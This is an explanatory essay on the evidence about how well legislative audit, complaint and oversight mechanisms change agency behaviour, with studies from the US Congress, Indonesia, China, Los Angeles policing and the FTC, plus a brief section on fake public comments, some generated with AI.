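Most research on congressional oversight counts hearings, which measures committees' effort but not whether agencies change. To measure change, researchers need an outcome they can compare across very different agencies. Feinstein tracked whether problems that drew public criticism came up again. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, tracked how much money agencies paid out by mistake. Both studies test Congress, but the best experiments on monitoring come from other countries, and most of them test government auditors rather than legislators.

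### Do problems recur less often after a hearing?

Feinstein collected 14,431 agency "infractions" from 1991 to 2012. These were criticisms of agencies, not necessarily breaches of the law, and came from inspectors general, GAO's lists of top challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year, and whether the agency drew criticism on the same subject in the year after that.

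Simply comparing problems that had hearings with problems that didn't would be misleading, because hearings will look useless if committees tend to choose hard problems and effective if they choose easy ones. After the Firestone deaths, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the traffic safety agency on several points. A House subcommittee took up two of them, an overdue accident-data system and an overdue rule on tire-pressure warnings. The agency then completed the data system but still had not settled the rule more than two years later. The subcommittee ignored the agency's cost overruns, which continued, and the lack of peer review among its analysts, which the agency fixed anyway. But having eight analysts check each other's work is much easier than writing a technical rule for the car industry.

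Feinstein therefore matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with a similar one that didn't. Both infractions in a pair concerned the same one of 42 subjects and came from the same two-year Congress. They were also as close as possible on nine other factors, including the political distance between the agency, the committee and Congress, the type of agency, and the amount of criticism. For example, a complaint about lax enforcement at one agency might be matched with one at another agency that had a similar political outlook and press coverage.

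Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a difference of about 7.6 percentage points. Recurrence was 18.5% less likely after a hearing. About 236 infractions a year led to a hearing, so these rates imply about 18 fewer repeats a year. Feinstein's article says 47, which is hard to reconcile with the rates. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the president's party controlled the House. For the most politically sensitive infractions, such as those involving new rules or appointees' ethics, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

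Matching can only account for factors in Feinstein's data, which don't include how hard each problem was to fix or how much a particular donor or legislator cared about it. Feinstein also found that committees hold more hearings when their views are close to those of the full chamber, presumably because the threat of a new law is then more believable. Committees may already be holding the hearings that are most likely to work, in which case additional hearings would achieve less, on average, than the existing ones.

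The study also measures repeated criticism, which is not quite the same as a repeated problem. An inspector general might stop raising a subject once Congress has taken it up, even if the problem remains. But some agencies probably fix problems because they fear a hearing. Feinstein's method counts those problems as resolved without a hearing, which makes hearings look less effective than they are.

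### Do hearings reduce improper payments?

An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. Medicare might pay for a powered wheelchair without the required authorization, or the Labor Department might pay unemployment benefits to a fraudster. Such payments came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. They suit police-patrol oversight because people who receive too much money have little reason to complain. Members of Congress rarely contact agencies about them either. Ban and Hill examined 34,419 contacts between legislators and 11 agencies, and only 80 concerned payment problems.

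Ban and Hill combined agencies' error rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021 with records of hearings on improper payments. They compared how an agency's error rate changed after its officials testified with how rates changed at agencies whose officials had not testified. This removes permanent differences between agencies, as well as anything that affected all agencies in the same year, such as a new law or a recession. They also tried several ways of modeling the effect:

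| Method | Estimated effect of a hearing on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Steady decline, measured by agency | Falls by about 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Steady decline, measured by program | Falls by about 0.17 points a year |
| One-time change | About 1.5 points lower on average in later years |
| Steps to avoid comparisons with agencies that had already had a hearing | No substantial effect, but very imprecise |

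Ban and Hill rely mainly on the steady declines, which they consider small. The average error rate was 5.9% in 2021, so a program that started at that rate and improved by 0.17 points a year would cut it by less than a sixth in five years. In their example, a federal highway program made $697 million in improper payments in 2021. Reducing its error rate by 0.2 points would save $99 million and leave almost $600 million in improper payments.

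The other two estimates make the size of the effect much less certain. A lasting reduction of 1.5 points would be about a quarter of the 2021 average, which seems like a good result for a few hearings. But the main method sometimes compares an agency that has just had a hearing with one that had a hearing earlier and may still be changing as a result. When Ban and Hill removed those comparisons, they could no longer detect a substantial effect. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a fairly useful one.

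Hearings have not solved the problem of improper payments. Congress held dozens of hearings and passed five laws on the subject, yet the average improper payment rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Part of that change may reflect which programs had to report their errors. Ban and Hill also looked at 75 House Appropriations Committee reports that mentioned improper payments and found no clear effect.

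#### Why did recorded errors rise at first?

Recorded error rates seemed to rise by about 0.6 points at the agency level in the year of a hearing, though this estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think the agencies were finding more of their mistakes rather than making more. Agencies estimate their errors by checking a sample of the previous year's payments, so a hearing in 2010 can affect how carefully an agency examines its 2010 payments in 2011.

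Suppose 6% of an agency's payments are wrong and its reviewers catch two thirds of these errors, so it reports an error rate of 4%. After a hearing, the reviewers catch five sixths of the errors and the reported rate rises to 5%, although the true rate is still 6%. Punishing the agency for this increase would give it a reason to look for errors less carefully.

Some of the later decline may also come from reviewers gradually losing interest, which would bring the reported rate back to 4% even if the agency made as many mistakes as ever. This probably can't explain the whole decline, because the one-time estimate puts rates after a hearing below their earlier level.

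#### Was this a fair test of oversight?

Improper payments are in one respect a favorable test of hearings, because presidents and members of Congress from both parties have pushed agencies to reduce them. An agency therefore can't protect itself by pleasing one politician who holds a veto, and its officials don't receive conflicting instructions. The subject also attracts little publicity, so members have less reason to use the hearings to embarrass their opponents. Ban and Hill suggest that if hearings accomplish little under these conditions, they may accomplish even less when Congress and the president disagree.

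In another respect the test is hard, because a hearing can put pressure on officials who aren't trying but can't produce missing records. The Treasury's error rate is above 20% largely because the tax service has trouble confirming who qualifies for a tax credit for low-income workers. Other agencies lack documents that applicants never supplied. Hearings might work better against an agency that could easily do what Congress wants but prefers not to.

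This may be why Feinstein's results look more encouraging. Many of the infractions in that study had a definite remedy, such as finishing a database or publishing an overdue rule. An agency has to complete a task like that only once, but it has to keep working to hold down an error rate.

### What did audits achieve in Indonesia?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at village meetings.

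Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The other villages faced the usual 4% chance of an audit. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials risked public disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

To measure corruption, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices, and villagers reported what they had earned. Olken also built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during construction. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. On average, about 24% of reported spending was unaccounted for.

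According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, which would be about $750 on a typical project. The effect was stronger where officials would soon face an election. The auditors came from an agency that many people considered corrupt, so patrol oversight can apparently work even when the auditors are far from ideal.

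But almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would not have proved theft in court. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was a safer way to profit from the road.

#### Did citizens do as well as auditors?

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. The accountability meetings usually attracted only 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite, out of about 2,500 adults. In some villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, the team also gave people anonymous comment forms and summarized their answers at the meetings.

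Neither approach reduced missing spending much on average. The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages, but not from materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to notice if their pay went missing, but anyone could leave counting the truckloads of gravel to somebody else. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, so that village leaders couldn't steer the forms to their supporters.

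Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later reanalyzed the same experiment in a draft also titled *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages that were not certain to be audited, but the effect disappeared in villages that expected an audit. Villagers may have seen little point in doing a job that the government was already doing. If so, combining patrols with alarms may achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, because people stop raising the alarm when they expect a patrol.

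#### Do these results apply to legislatures?

Olken's experiment tested auditing in general rather than legislative oversight of agencies. The auditors worked for the central government, and they audited village officials building a single road, not career civil servants with years of specialized knowledge. The experiment also tested near-certain audits, whereas a legislature usually checks only a small sample of an agency's decisions. We can't infer from its results how much corruption would fall if the chance of an audit rose from 4% to, say, 15%.

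In Brazil, the chance of an audit was much lower, and the federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. This evidence also concerns auditors rather than legislators, but it suggests that an audit can have some effect after the auditors have left.

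An experiment in Uganda is closer to legislative oversight. Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, studied a program that trained local elected politicians to oversee officials and gave them financial information. Monitoring and public services improved only where the ruling party had a weaker hold. Elsewhere, politicians may have lacked a reason to use the information against officials on their own side.

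### What happens when overseers see only part of the work?

The Indonesian auditors could check receipts more easily than they could prove theft. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) analyzes a similar difficulty in overseeing regulation. A court can see whether an agency has compiled a thick file and answered every comment. It is less able to judge whether the science is sound, and it can't see the informal conversations where officials work out what will be practical. Both the visible and the invisible work improve the final rule.

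In the model, the overseer is a court or the White House office that reviews regulations. It can block a new rule but not write one, and it approves a rule only if it expects the rule to be better than existing policy. The agency also wants a good rule, but it would rather spend less effort.

Suppose each of the two kinds of work adds 4 times the square root of the weeks spent on it to a rule's quality. The burden on the agency is the square of the total number of weeks, divided by 16. Left alone, the agency spends four weeks on each kind of work. The rule then has a quality of 16 and the burden is 4, so the agency's net benefit is 12.

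Now suppose a court considers existing policy to be worth about 19.5. The court can't demand more of the work it doesn't see, so the agency has to satisfy it by doing more visible work. The agency spends 15 weeks on the file and cuts the invisible work to one week. Quality rises to 19.5, so oversight has improved the rule. But if the agency had divided the same 16 weeks equally between the two, quality would have been about 22.6.

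This waste can also stop useful rules. A quality of 19.5 and a cost of 16 leave the agency with 3.5, so it will abandon the rule if it values existing policy at 5. The equal division would have left it with 6.6, so both the agency and the court would have preferred that rule to existing policy. The agency can't get that rule approved because the court can't tell whether the invisible work was done.

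Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that overseers should become more expert, or make it easier for agencies to show their work. In their model, forcing agencies to disclose more doesn't help, because agencies already want overseers to see their effort. This result depends on both sides agreeing about what makes a rule better. An agency that is doing something the overseer would oppose has reason to hide it.

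The model doesn't describe hearings exactly, because a congressional committee can't veto a rule, but the temptation is similar. The health department seems to have reduced improper payments largely by teaching providers to submit the right documents. That may prevent real waste if the missing document was proof that a patient needed treatment. But if the patient plainly needed the treatment, better paperwork will lower the error rate without saving any money.

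### What became of the dismissed inspectors general?

Patrols also need people to carry them out. Inspectors general supplied many of the criticisms in Feinstein's data, and since 2010 the law has required them to check every year whether agencies follow the rules on improper payments. If a president removes inspectors who report embarrassing problems, an agency's record may improve simply because fewer people are examining it.

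President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including all but two of those at cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. In his first term, Trump had dismissed inspectors while citing little more than a loss of confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons," Law & Crime reported.

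Eight of the inspectors sued in February 2025, arguing that the president had not given the required notice or reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes concluded in September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the president could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and that losing 30 days in the job was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify a court order. By then Trump had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies.

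Reyes postponed the remaining questions, including whether the inspectors could get other remedies, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. In 2026 the Court ruled that this power is unlimited, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The decision probably doesn't help the inspectors, but it doesn't obviously settle their case, because the law already let a president dismiss an inspector general and only required notice and an explanation.

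The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing and last updated its docket in July 2026. Courts are still working out how far the Supreme Court's decision reaches. In November 2026 an appeals court was considering whether Trump could remove members of two other government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

Inspectors who remain may also have become more cautious. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development after the inspector's office reported on the possible consequences of dismantling the agency. The administration gave no reason, according to *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by American Oversight, which campaigns against such dismissals. Other inspectors could reasonably worry that the report was the cause, though the timing doesn't prove it.

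## When do complaints work, and when does nobody complain?

Fire-alarm oversight relies on complaints from the public, so it can continue even when a president stops police-patrol oversight by dismissing an inspector general. But it works only if someone notices a violation and reports it, and an official then has a reason to act. A very large experiment in China tested that last condition.

### What happened when volunteers reported polluting plants?

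China requires its largest industrial polluters to install equipment that records their emissions every hour, and regulators and the public can see the readings in real time. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied all 24,620 plants in this system, which account for more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Despite this monitoring, more than a third of the plants broke a pollution standard in 2019.

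Local environmental agencies decide what to do about these violations. Before imposing a large fine, they must inspect the plant, issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again. Local politicians also press them to be lenient with firms that matter to the local economy. Most violations would have been simple to fix. The researchers joined a handful of inspections and learned that almost all the large polluters already had the necessary equipment but sometimes switched it off to save energy.

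From May to December 2020, the researchers checked the readings every day. They had randomly divided the plants into three groups, which determined what happened after a violation:

- **No appeal (one seventh of plants):** The researchers did nothing.
- **Private appeal (five sevenths):** A volunteer complained to the local agency by direct message, website or hotline, or phoned the firm.
- **Public appeal (one seventh):** A volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local agency.

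The volunteers filed 2,941 appeals, with much the same content in public and in private.

| Group | Chance of a violation on a given day | Change compared with no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 0.94% | |
| Private appeal | About 0.71% | Down about 24% |
| Public appeal | About 0.36% | Down about 62% |

Public appeals also reduced the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. Private appeals had much smaller effects on both, and those effects could have been due to chance. The volunteers' choice of private channel made no detectable difference.

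The researchers also paid a promotion company to give half of the public posts about ten likes and shares each. The other public posts averaged fewer than one. This small amount of attention raised the chance of a reply by about 6 percentage points, from 15.5%, and the chance of an on-site inspection by nearly 65%.

Inspectors who respond to complaints might neglect the plants that nobody complains about. To test this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the appeal groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants without appeals did not clearly pollute more in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities. Sulfur dioxide in the air was also about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, though that estimate is noisy.

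### Why did regulators respond?

The appeals in China worked by putting pressure on regulators. They can't have worked by helping regulators detect violations, because regulators already had the readings, whereas in Olken's experiment in Indonesia villagers had to discover for themselves that money was missing. The Chinese regulators told the researchers that they had to balance growth against the risk of protests, which could end their careers, and a public complaint suggests that other people may be angry too.

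Although the central government sets the standards, local regulators responded no more than usual when volunteers threatened to take a private complaint to a higher level of government. Higher officials could already see complaints made through the national hotline and website, so the threat may have added little. Buntaine and colleagues also found that agency chiefs nearing the end of a five-year term, when most promotions happen, responded more strongly to public appeals. Before the experiment, plants in those chiefs' areas had committed more violations. This fits the idea that ambitious officials tolerate pollution until the public complains, though these chiefs may have differed from the others in other ways.

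The central government still matters in this account because it published the readings, opened the complaint channels and made unrest a threat to local officials' careers. It had delegated enforcement to local agencies that preferred not to enforce, and public complaints made enforcement in their interest. A regulator with less to fear from protests might ignore a complaint with ten likes.

The complaints were about firms, and the remedy was for the regulator to enforce more, so the experiment shows that an alarm can correct an agency that enforces too little. It doesn't test complaints that an agency has exceeded its powers, which the agency has more reason to resist. It also doesn't show that people will complain without being asked, because the researchers recruited the volunteers through environmental groups and checked the violations for them.

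### Legislators need help to act on a complaint

A Chinese regulator could respond to a post by sending an inspector, but a member of Congress who wants to challenge an agency's rule has to understand it first. *What Happens After the Alarm?* examines who does that work, using a 1997 dispute over the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to tighten its smog and soot standards. Hall and Miler interviewed 15 lobbyists and counted the arguments that each of the 51 members of a House committee made for or against the plan in letters and hearings.

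Both sides spent most of their time on members who already agreed with them. Lobbyists prepared data, explained the research and drafted questions for hearings. One described "panic calls" from young staffers who needed something for their members to ask. Hall and Miler estimate that a member who supported the plan would make about one argument for it with no contact from health and environmental groups, and almost four after 30 contacts. On the other side, 30 contacts with industry lobbyists raised the expected number from 2.5 to about four, and 80 contacts added about ten. Campaign contributions had no clear effect.

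Industry had about twice as many contacts with committee members as its opponents did. It contacted nine members at least 30 times each, while the health and environmental groups contacted only one member more than 30 times. The committee's most senior members, who made more use of each contact, also sided with industry. So an alarm gets a stronger response when the people who raise it can also pay to follow it up.

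Lobbyists may have concentrated on members who were going to be active anyway. Hall and Miler found no sign of this, but their evidence is limited to 51 legislators and one unusually prominent rule. They measured how hard legislators pushed the agency, but not whether it gave way. President Clinton approved the revised standards in June 1997, despite industry's advantage.

### Who stays silent?

People who belong to no organized group may never complain. During the Chinese experiment, ordinary citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints of their own, but only 5,478 (about 2%) were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. Anyone could check the emissions readings online, but few people did. One environmental group in Jiangsu province, however, had used them to file 1,579 complaints on Weibo in 2018. Publishing an agency's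 records may therefore achieve little unless some group takes on the job of reading them.

Other people know about a violation but fear the consequences of reporting it. In New York City, police stops of Black residents tended to increase after months in which Black residents filed more complaints about the police, according to *Complaints about Police Misconduct Have Adverse Effects for Black Civilians*. This doesn't prove retaliation, since tension in a neighborhood could increase both complaints and stops. But people who suspect retaliation have a reason to keep quiet even if they are wrong.

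Secrecy can prevent complaints, because people whose phones an intelligence agency taps usually don't know it. In most policy areas Congress can get information from think tanks and interest groups, but on intelligence it is "on its own," as the political scientist Amy Zegart told Good Authority. Members of the intelligence committees also can't tell voters much about their work, and a former CIA director told Zegart that committee service never gets a bridge built.

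Without outside complaints, Congress has to patrol, but at first it barely patrolled the CIA. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004) uses the papers of deceased legislators to compare congressional oversight of the agency in 1950, 1955 and 1958. Oversight was by far the most vigorous in 1958, but it was never systematic in that era. The press finally raised the alarm in late 1974, when it reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Two special committees, named after Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, then investigated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, their hearings showed how far the agencies might have abused their authority and suggested that permanent committees were needed to watch them.

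Congress created those committees, but Zegart argues in *Eyes on Spies* that it has persistently limited its own ability to use them. In an essay based on the same research, she blames a committee system that helps members get reelected and protects committees' turf. If patrols earn members as little credit as McCubbins and Schwartz thought, a secret agency can escape oversight especially easily, because its work produces few complaints and patrolling it earns even less credit than usual.

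### What if the complaints are fake?

The likes that prompted Chinese regulators to act were bought, and the regulators apparently couldn't tell or didn't check. Anyone who can manufacture public anger can exploit the same weakness.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. Another 9.3 million supported the rules under invented names, and a 19-year-old college student had used software to submit most of those.

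In principle, fake comments should matter little, because comments are not votes. An agency has to answer each important point only once, however many people raise it. But fake comments can mislead legislators who treat the totals as a measure of public opinion, and they can bury useful comments. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 contain new evidence, and has time to read 2,000 at random. It will find about 200 of those with new evidence. If somebody adds 90,000 fakes, it will find about 20.

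Software can remove identical comments, but AI can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to the federal government's website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. People Weiss asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance.

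Commercial campaigns now use similar tools. In 2025 Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits on gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board rejected the limits. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the emails came through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, and that some supposed senders told agency staff they had not written them. The emails may not have changed the board's decision, since the limits also had genuine opponents.

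An agency could require commenters to prove who they are, which would stop people from inventing names but also deter anyone who fears retaliation. Asking instead for evidence that staff can check avoids this problem, though it favors groups that can afford to collect it.

### When the people being policed do the complaining

The complainants in China wanted more enforcement, but a police force also gets complaints from the people it arrests, who want less. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied what happened when the Los Angeles police began to investigate every complaint and then largely stopped doing so.

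The department adopted the strict policy in 1998, after officers in an anti-gang unit turned out to have committed serious crimes. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. An officer could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months. Even a false complaint could therefore delay an officer's career, and many officers believed that gang members were coordinating complaints for that purpose. In November 2002, facing a huge backlog, the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered minor or frivolous, but it did not publicize the change.

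Prendergast compared arrests with reported crimes. The benchmark was the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighboring areas and did not change its oversight.

| Measure | 1998 to 2002 | After the rules were relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| City police: arrests per crime | Down 40% | Back to the 1998 level by 2006 |
| City police: arrests per serious crime | Down 29% | Recovered about half the loss by 2006 |
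| City police: narcotics arrests | Down 45% | Recovered completely by 2006 |
| Sheriff: arrests per crime | Changed by no more than 4% | Changed by no more than 4% |

Arrests per crime fell at 17 of the city's 18 police stations. Officers began staying in their cars and avoiding encounters that might lead to a complaint, a style of policing they called "drive and wave". In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

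The 1998 policy followed a scandal that could have affected policing in other ways. The 2002 change is a better test because most of the public didn't know about it. But it came only weeks after William Bratton, who was known for aggressive policing of minor crime in New York, took over as chief. Some of the recovery in arrests may be due to his priorities rather than the complaint rules.

The effect on crime is less certain. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose 49% in the city and stayed flat in the sheriff's areas. Homicides in the city then fell after the rules changed. But trends in the two areas already differed before 1998, and Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime overall.

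More arrests were not necessarily an improvement either. After 2002, officers' use of force rose by about 35% relative to serious crime, and the new process filtered out many complaints that weren't frivolous. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld only 41 of 2,095 complaints about discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorized force or discourtesy. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (Prendergast 2001) describes a choice between internal overseers who are biased against the public and external ones who make officials too afraid of an investigation. Los Angeles seems to have gone from the second problem to the first.

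#### How stricter oversight can backfire

Prendergast's model explains why some oversight can improve policing while more makes it worse. Suppose pursuing a suspect properly is worth 2 to an officer, after allowing for the effort. Using excessive force is worth 3, because it makes an arrest more likely, and driving past is worth 0. One encounter in five goes differently than the officer intended, so an officer who means to avoid excessive force still has a 20% risk of being punished for it, and one who means to use it has an 80% risk.

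| Penalty for using force | Pursue properly | Pursue with force | Drive past | Officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0 | Use force |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Pursue properly |
| 12 | −0.4 | −6.6 | 0 | Drive past |

A penalty of 5 for force deters abuse, but a penalty of 12 also deters honest police work. If the officer also expects a penalty of 1 for ignoring a crime, driving past is worth −1, and the officer will pursue the suspect properly even when the penalty for force is 12. Complaints from suspects can therefore do more good when victims can also complain effectively.

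Crime victims are poor monitors of the police. In Los Angeles, only about one in five serious crimes led to an arrest, so a victim whose case ended without one couldn't tell whether the officer had tried. Of the 71 complaints that the department upheld for neglect of duty in early 2005, only 9 involved a failure to investigate properly. Drug offenses often have no victim to complain. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025) finds that in Chicago the burden of filing a complaint deters people, most of all potential crime victims who want help from the police.

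#### Do officers always withdraw?

Later studies suggest that they don't, and that withdrawal is not always harmful. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell 2025) examines a 2011 federal investigation of the Seattle police. Officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative, but serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2–3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops beforehand but more than 90% of the reduction. Officers seem to have given up mainly the stops that did the least to prevent crime.

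Rivera (2023) reports that oversight in Chicago reduced allegations of misconduct without changing crime or officers' activity, but that after a major scandal officers made fewer stops and crime rose. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) similarly finds that before a scandal, officers made more arrests if a complaint against them went to a supervisor who tended to open investigations, but after the scandal they made fewer. Officers may worry less about an investigation when they expect it to be fair, and a scandal could change that expectation.

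Oversight also doesn't necessarily affect the officers who most need it. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) studied two events that made complaint records public. Officers then made fewer arrests that ended without a conviction, but those with little recorded misconduct changed their behavior more than those with a lot.

#### What this means for other enforcers

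Many enforcement bodies face the same imbalance as the police and the benefits offices in Prendergast's earlier model. A restaurant closed by a food inspector can complain the same day, but if the inspector lets a dirty kitchen stay open, the diners who fall ill may blame something else.

Ignoring the restaurants would still be a mistake, because some of their complaints will be justified. The Los Angeles evidence suggests that a complaint should not lead to a penalty, such as a blocked promotion, until someone has investigated it. Prendergast also proposes checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up properly. This is police-patrol oversight aimed at cases in which the enforcer did nothing and nobody knew enough to complain.

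## Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

In the late 1970s, whole industries complained directly to Congress about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whereas the complaints about the Los Angeles police came from the people they arrested. The FTC enforces US laws against unfair competition and against unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress created it in 1914, gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, and for decades left the word "unfair" largely undefined. By 1979, many politicians and journalists considered it the classic example of an agency that had gone beyond its mandate. Political scientists still disagree about whether it had.

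### A decade of consumer activism

For years politicians used the FTC mainly to give jobs to their supporters, according to Wikisum's notes on a 1987 article by Terry Moe. After the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticized the agency in a report, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who replaced much of the staff and made the FTC an active defender of consumers. One of them, Miles Kirkpatrick, had led a study of the agency for the American Bar Association. At his Senate confirmation hearing, a senator praised him for seeing consumers' welfare as the FTC's main responsibility.

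Several senators on the Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs wanted the same thing. Weingast and Moran describe in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* how Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss held hearings on subjects the FTC later investigated. As late as 1977, members of Congress were still scolding the commission for making rules too slowly.

The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed that the FTC could write consumer protection rules for an entire industry instead of suing one company at a time. The act also made those rules harder to write by requiring the commission to hold hearings where opponents could cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and to support its conclusions with substantial evidence. It let the commission pay consumer groups to take part, so industry and consumers both gained influence over a more powerful agency, much as the theory of mirroring predicts.

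In 1978 the FTC proposed banning all television advertising to children too young to understand what advertisements are for. It also proposed banning advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most harmful to their teeth. The plan, nicknamed "kid-vid," united food companies, toy makers, broadcasters and advertising agencies against the commission. The FTC was also suing the largest oil companies and cereal makers and investigating insurers, used-car dealers, funeral directors and opticians. Almost every member of Congress had some of these businesses in their state or district.

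### Congress pushes back

The Senate held hostile hearings in September 1979. These were more a response to fire alarms than a patrol, since the industries had already taken their complaints to legislators. In May 1980 the commission closed for a day when its funding lapsed.

Later that month Congress passed the FTC Improvements Act. The act barred the commission from restricting children's advertising as unfair and, for a time, from basing any new advertising rule on unfairness. It also required the commission to publish cost-benefit analyses of its more expensive rules. The FTC formally abandoned the children's advertising plan in 1981.

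The 1980 law also included a legislative veto, which let the House and Senate together block an FTC rule within 90 days without the president's signature. This helped Congress avoid a fait accompli. With such a veto in the earlier pollution example, the House and Senate could have stopped the agency from moving the limit from 5 to 7 even though the president preferred 7.

Congress used this veto in 1982 against a rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose major defects they knew about. The vote was 69 to 27 in the Senate and 286 to 133 in the House. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without passing a bill and sending it to the president. Two weeks later the Court applied the same reasoning to the FTC veto. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to pass a bill overturning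 a new rule, but the president can veto that bill.

The FTC could now have reissued the used-car rule in its original form, but in 1984 it adopted a version without the duty to disclose known defects. It may have been following Congress's wishes even though Congress could no longer veto its rules. But President Reagan's appointees were running the commission by then, and they may not have wanted the stronger rule either.

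Weingast and Moran thought the legislative veto was the wrong remedy. Congress had already put vetoes in 193 statutes without noticeably improving the agencies. The only systematic study they knew of found that the vetoes mainly gave committees more power, and they thought committees already had too much.

### The case for congressional control

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested whether the FTC had acted independently of Congress or under its control. They concluded that the agency had followed the wishes of its Senate subcommittee throughout the activist years. In their view, the clash of 1979 arose because the subcommittee had changed, and the agency, with many cases under way, could not change direction at once.

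After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, and only two of the six had served on it the year before. Average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Weingast and Moran measured what members wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores legislators from 0 to 100. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues.

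| Average ADA score | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Senate | 46 | 38 |
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |

The subcommittee did move sharply away from consumer activism, but something besides the turnover was making senators more conservative. The four new members, including Magnuson, were already in place in 1977, when the subcommittee was still more liberal than the Senate as a whole. Wendell Ford was chairman in both years, so the chairman's 18-point fall reflects a change in his own votes.

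Weingast and Moran ran a statistical test on the mix of cases the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. If the commission followed its subcommittee, a more liberal subcommittee should have led to more cases under new consumer laws and fewer under older ones. They found this pattern in three kinds of case. When ADA scores were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. It brought a smaller share under the laws on labeling fur, wool and textiles, and under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses from price discrimination.

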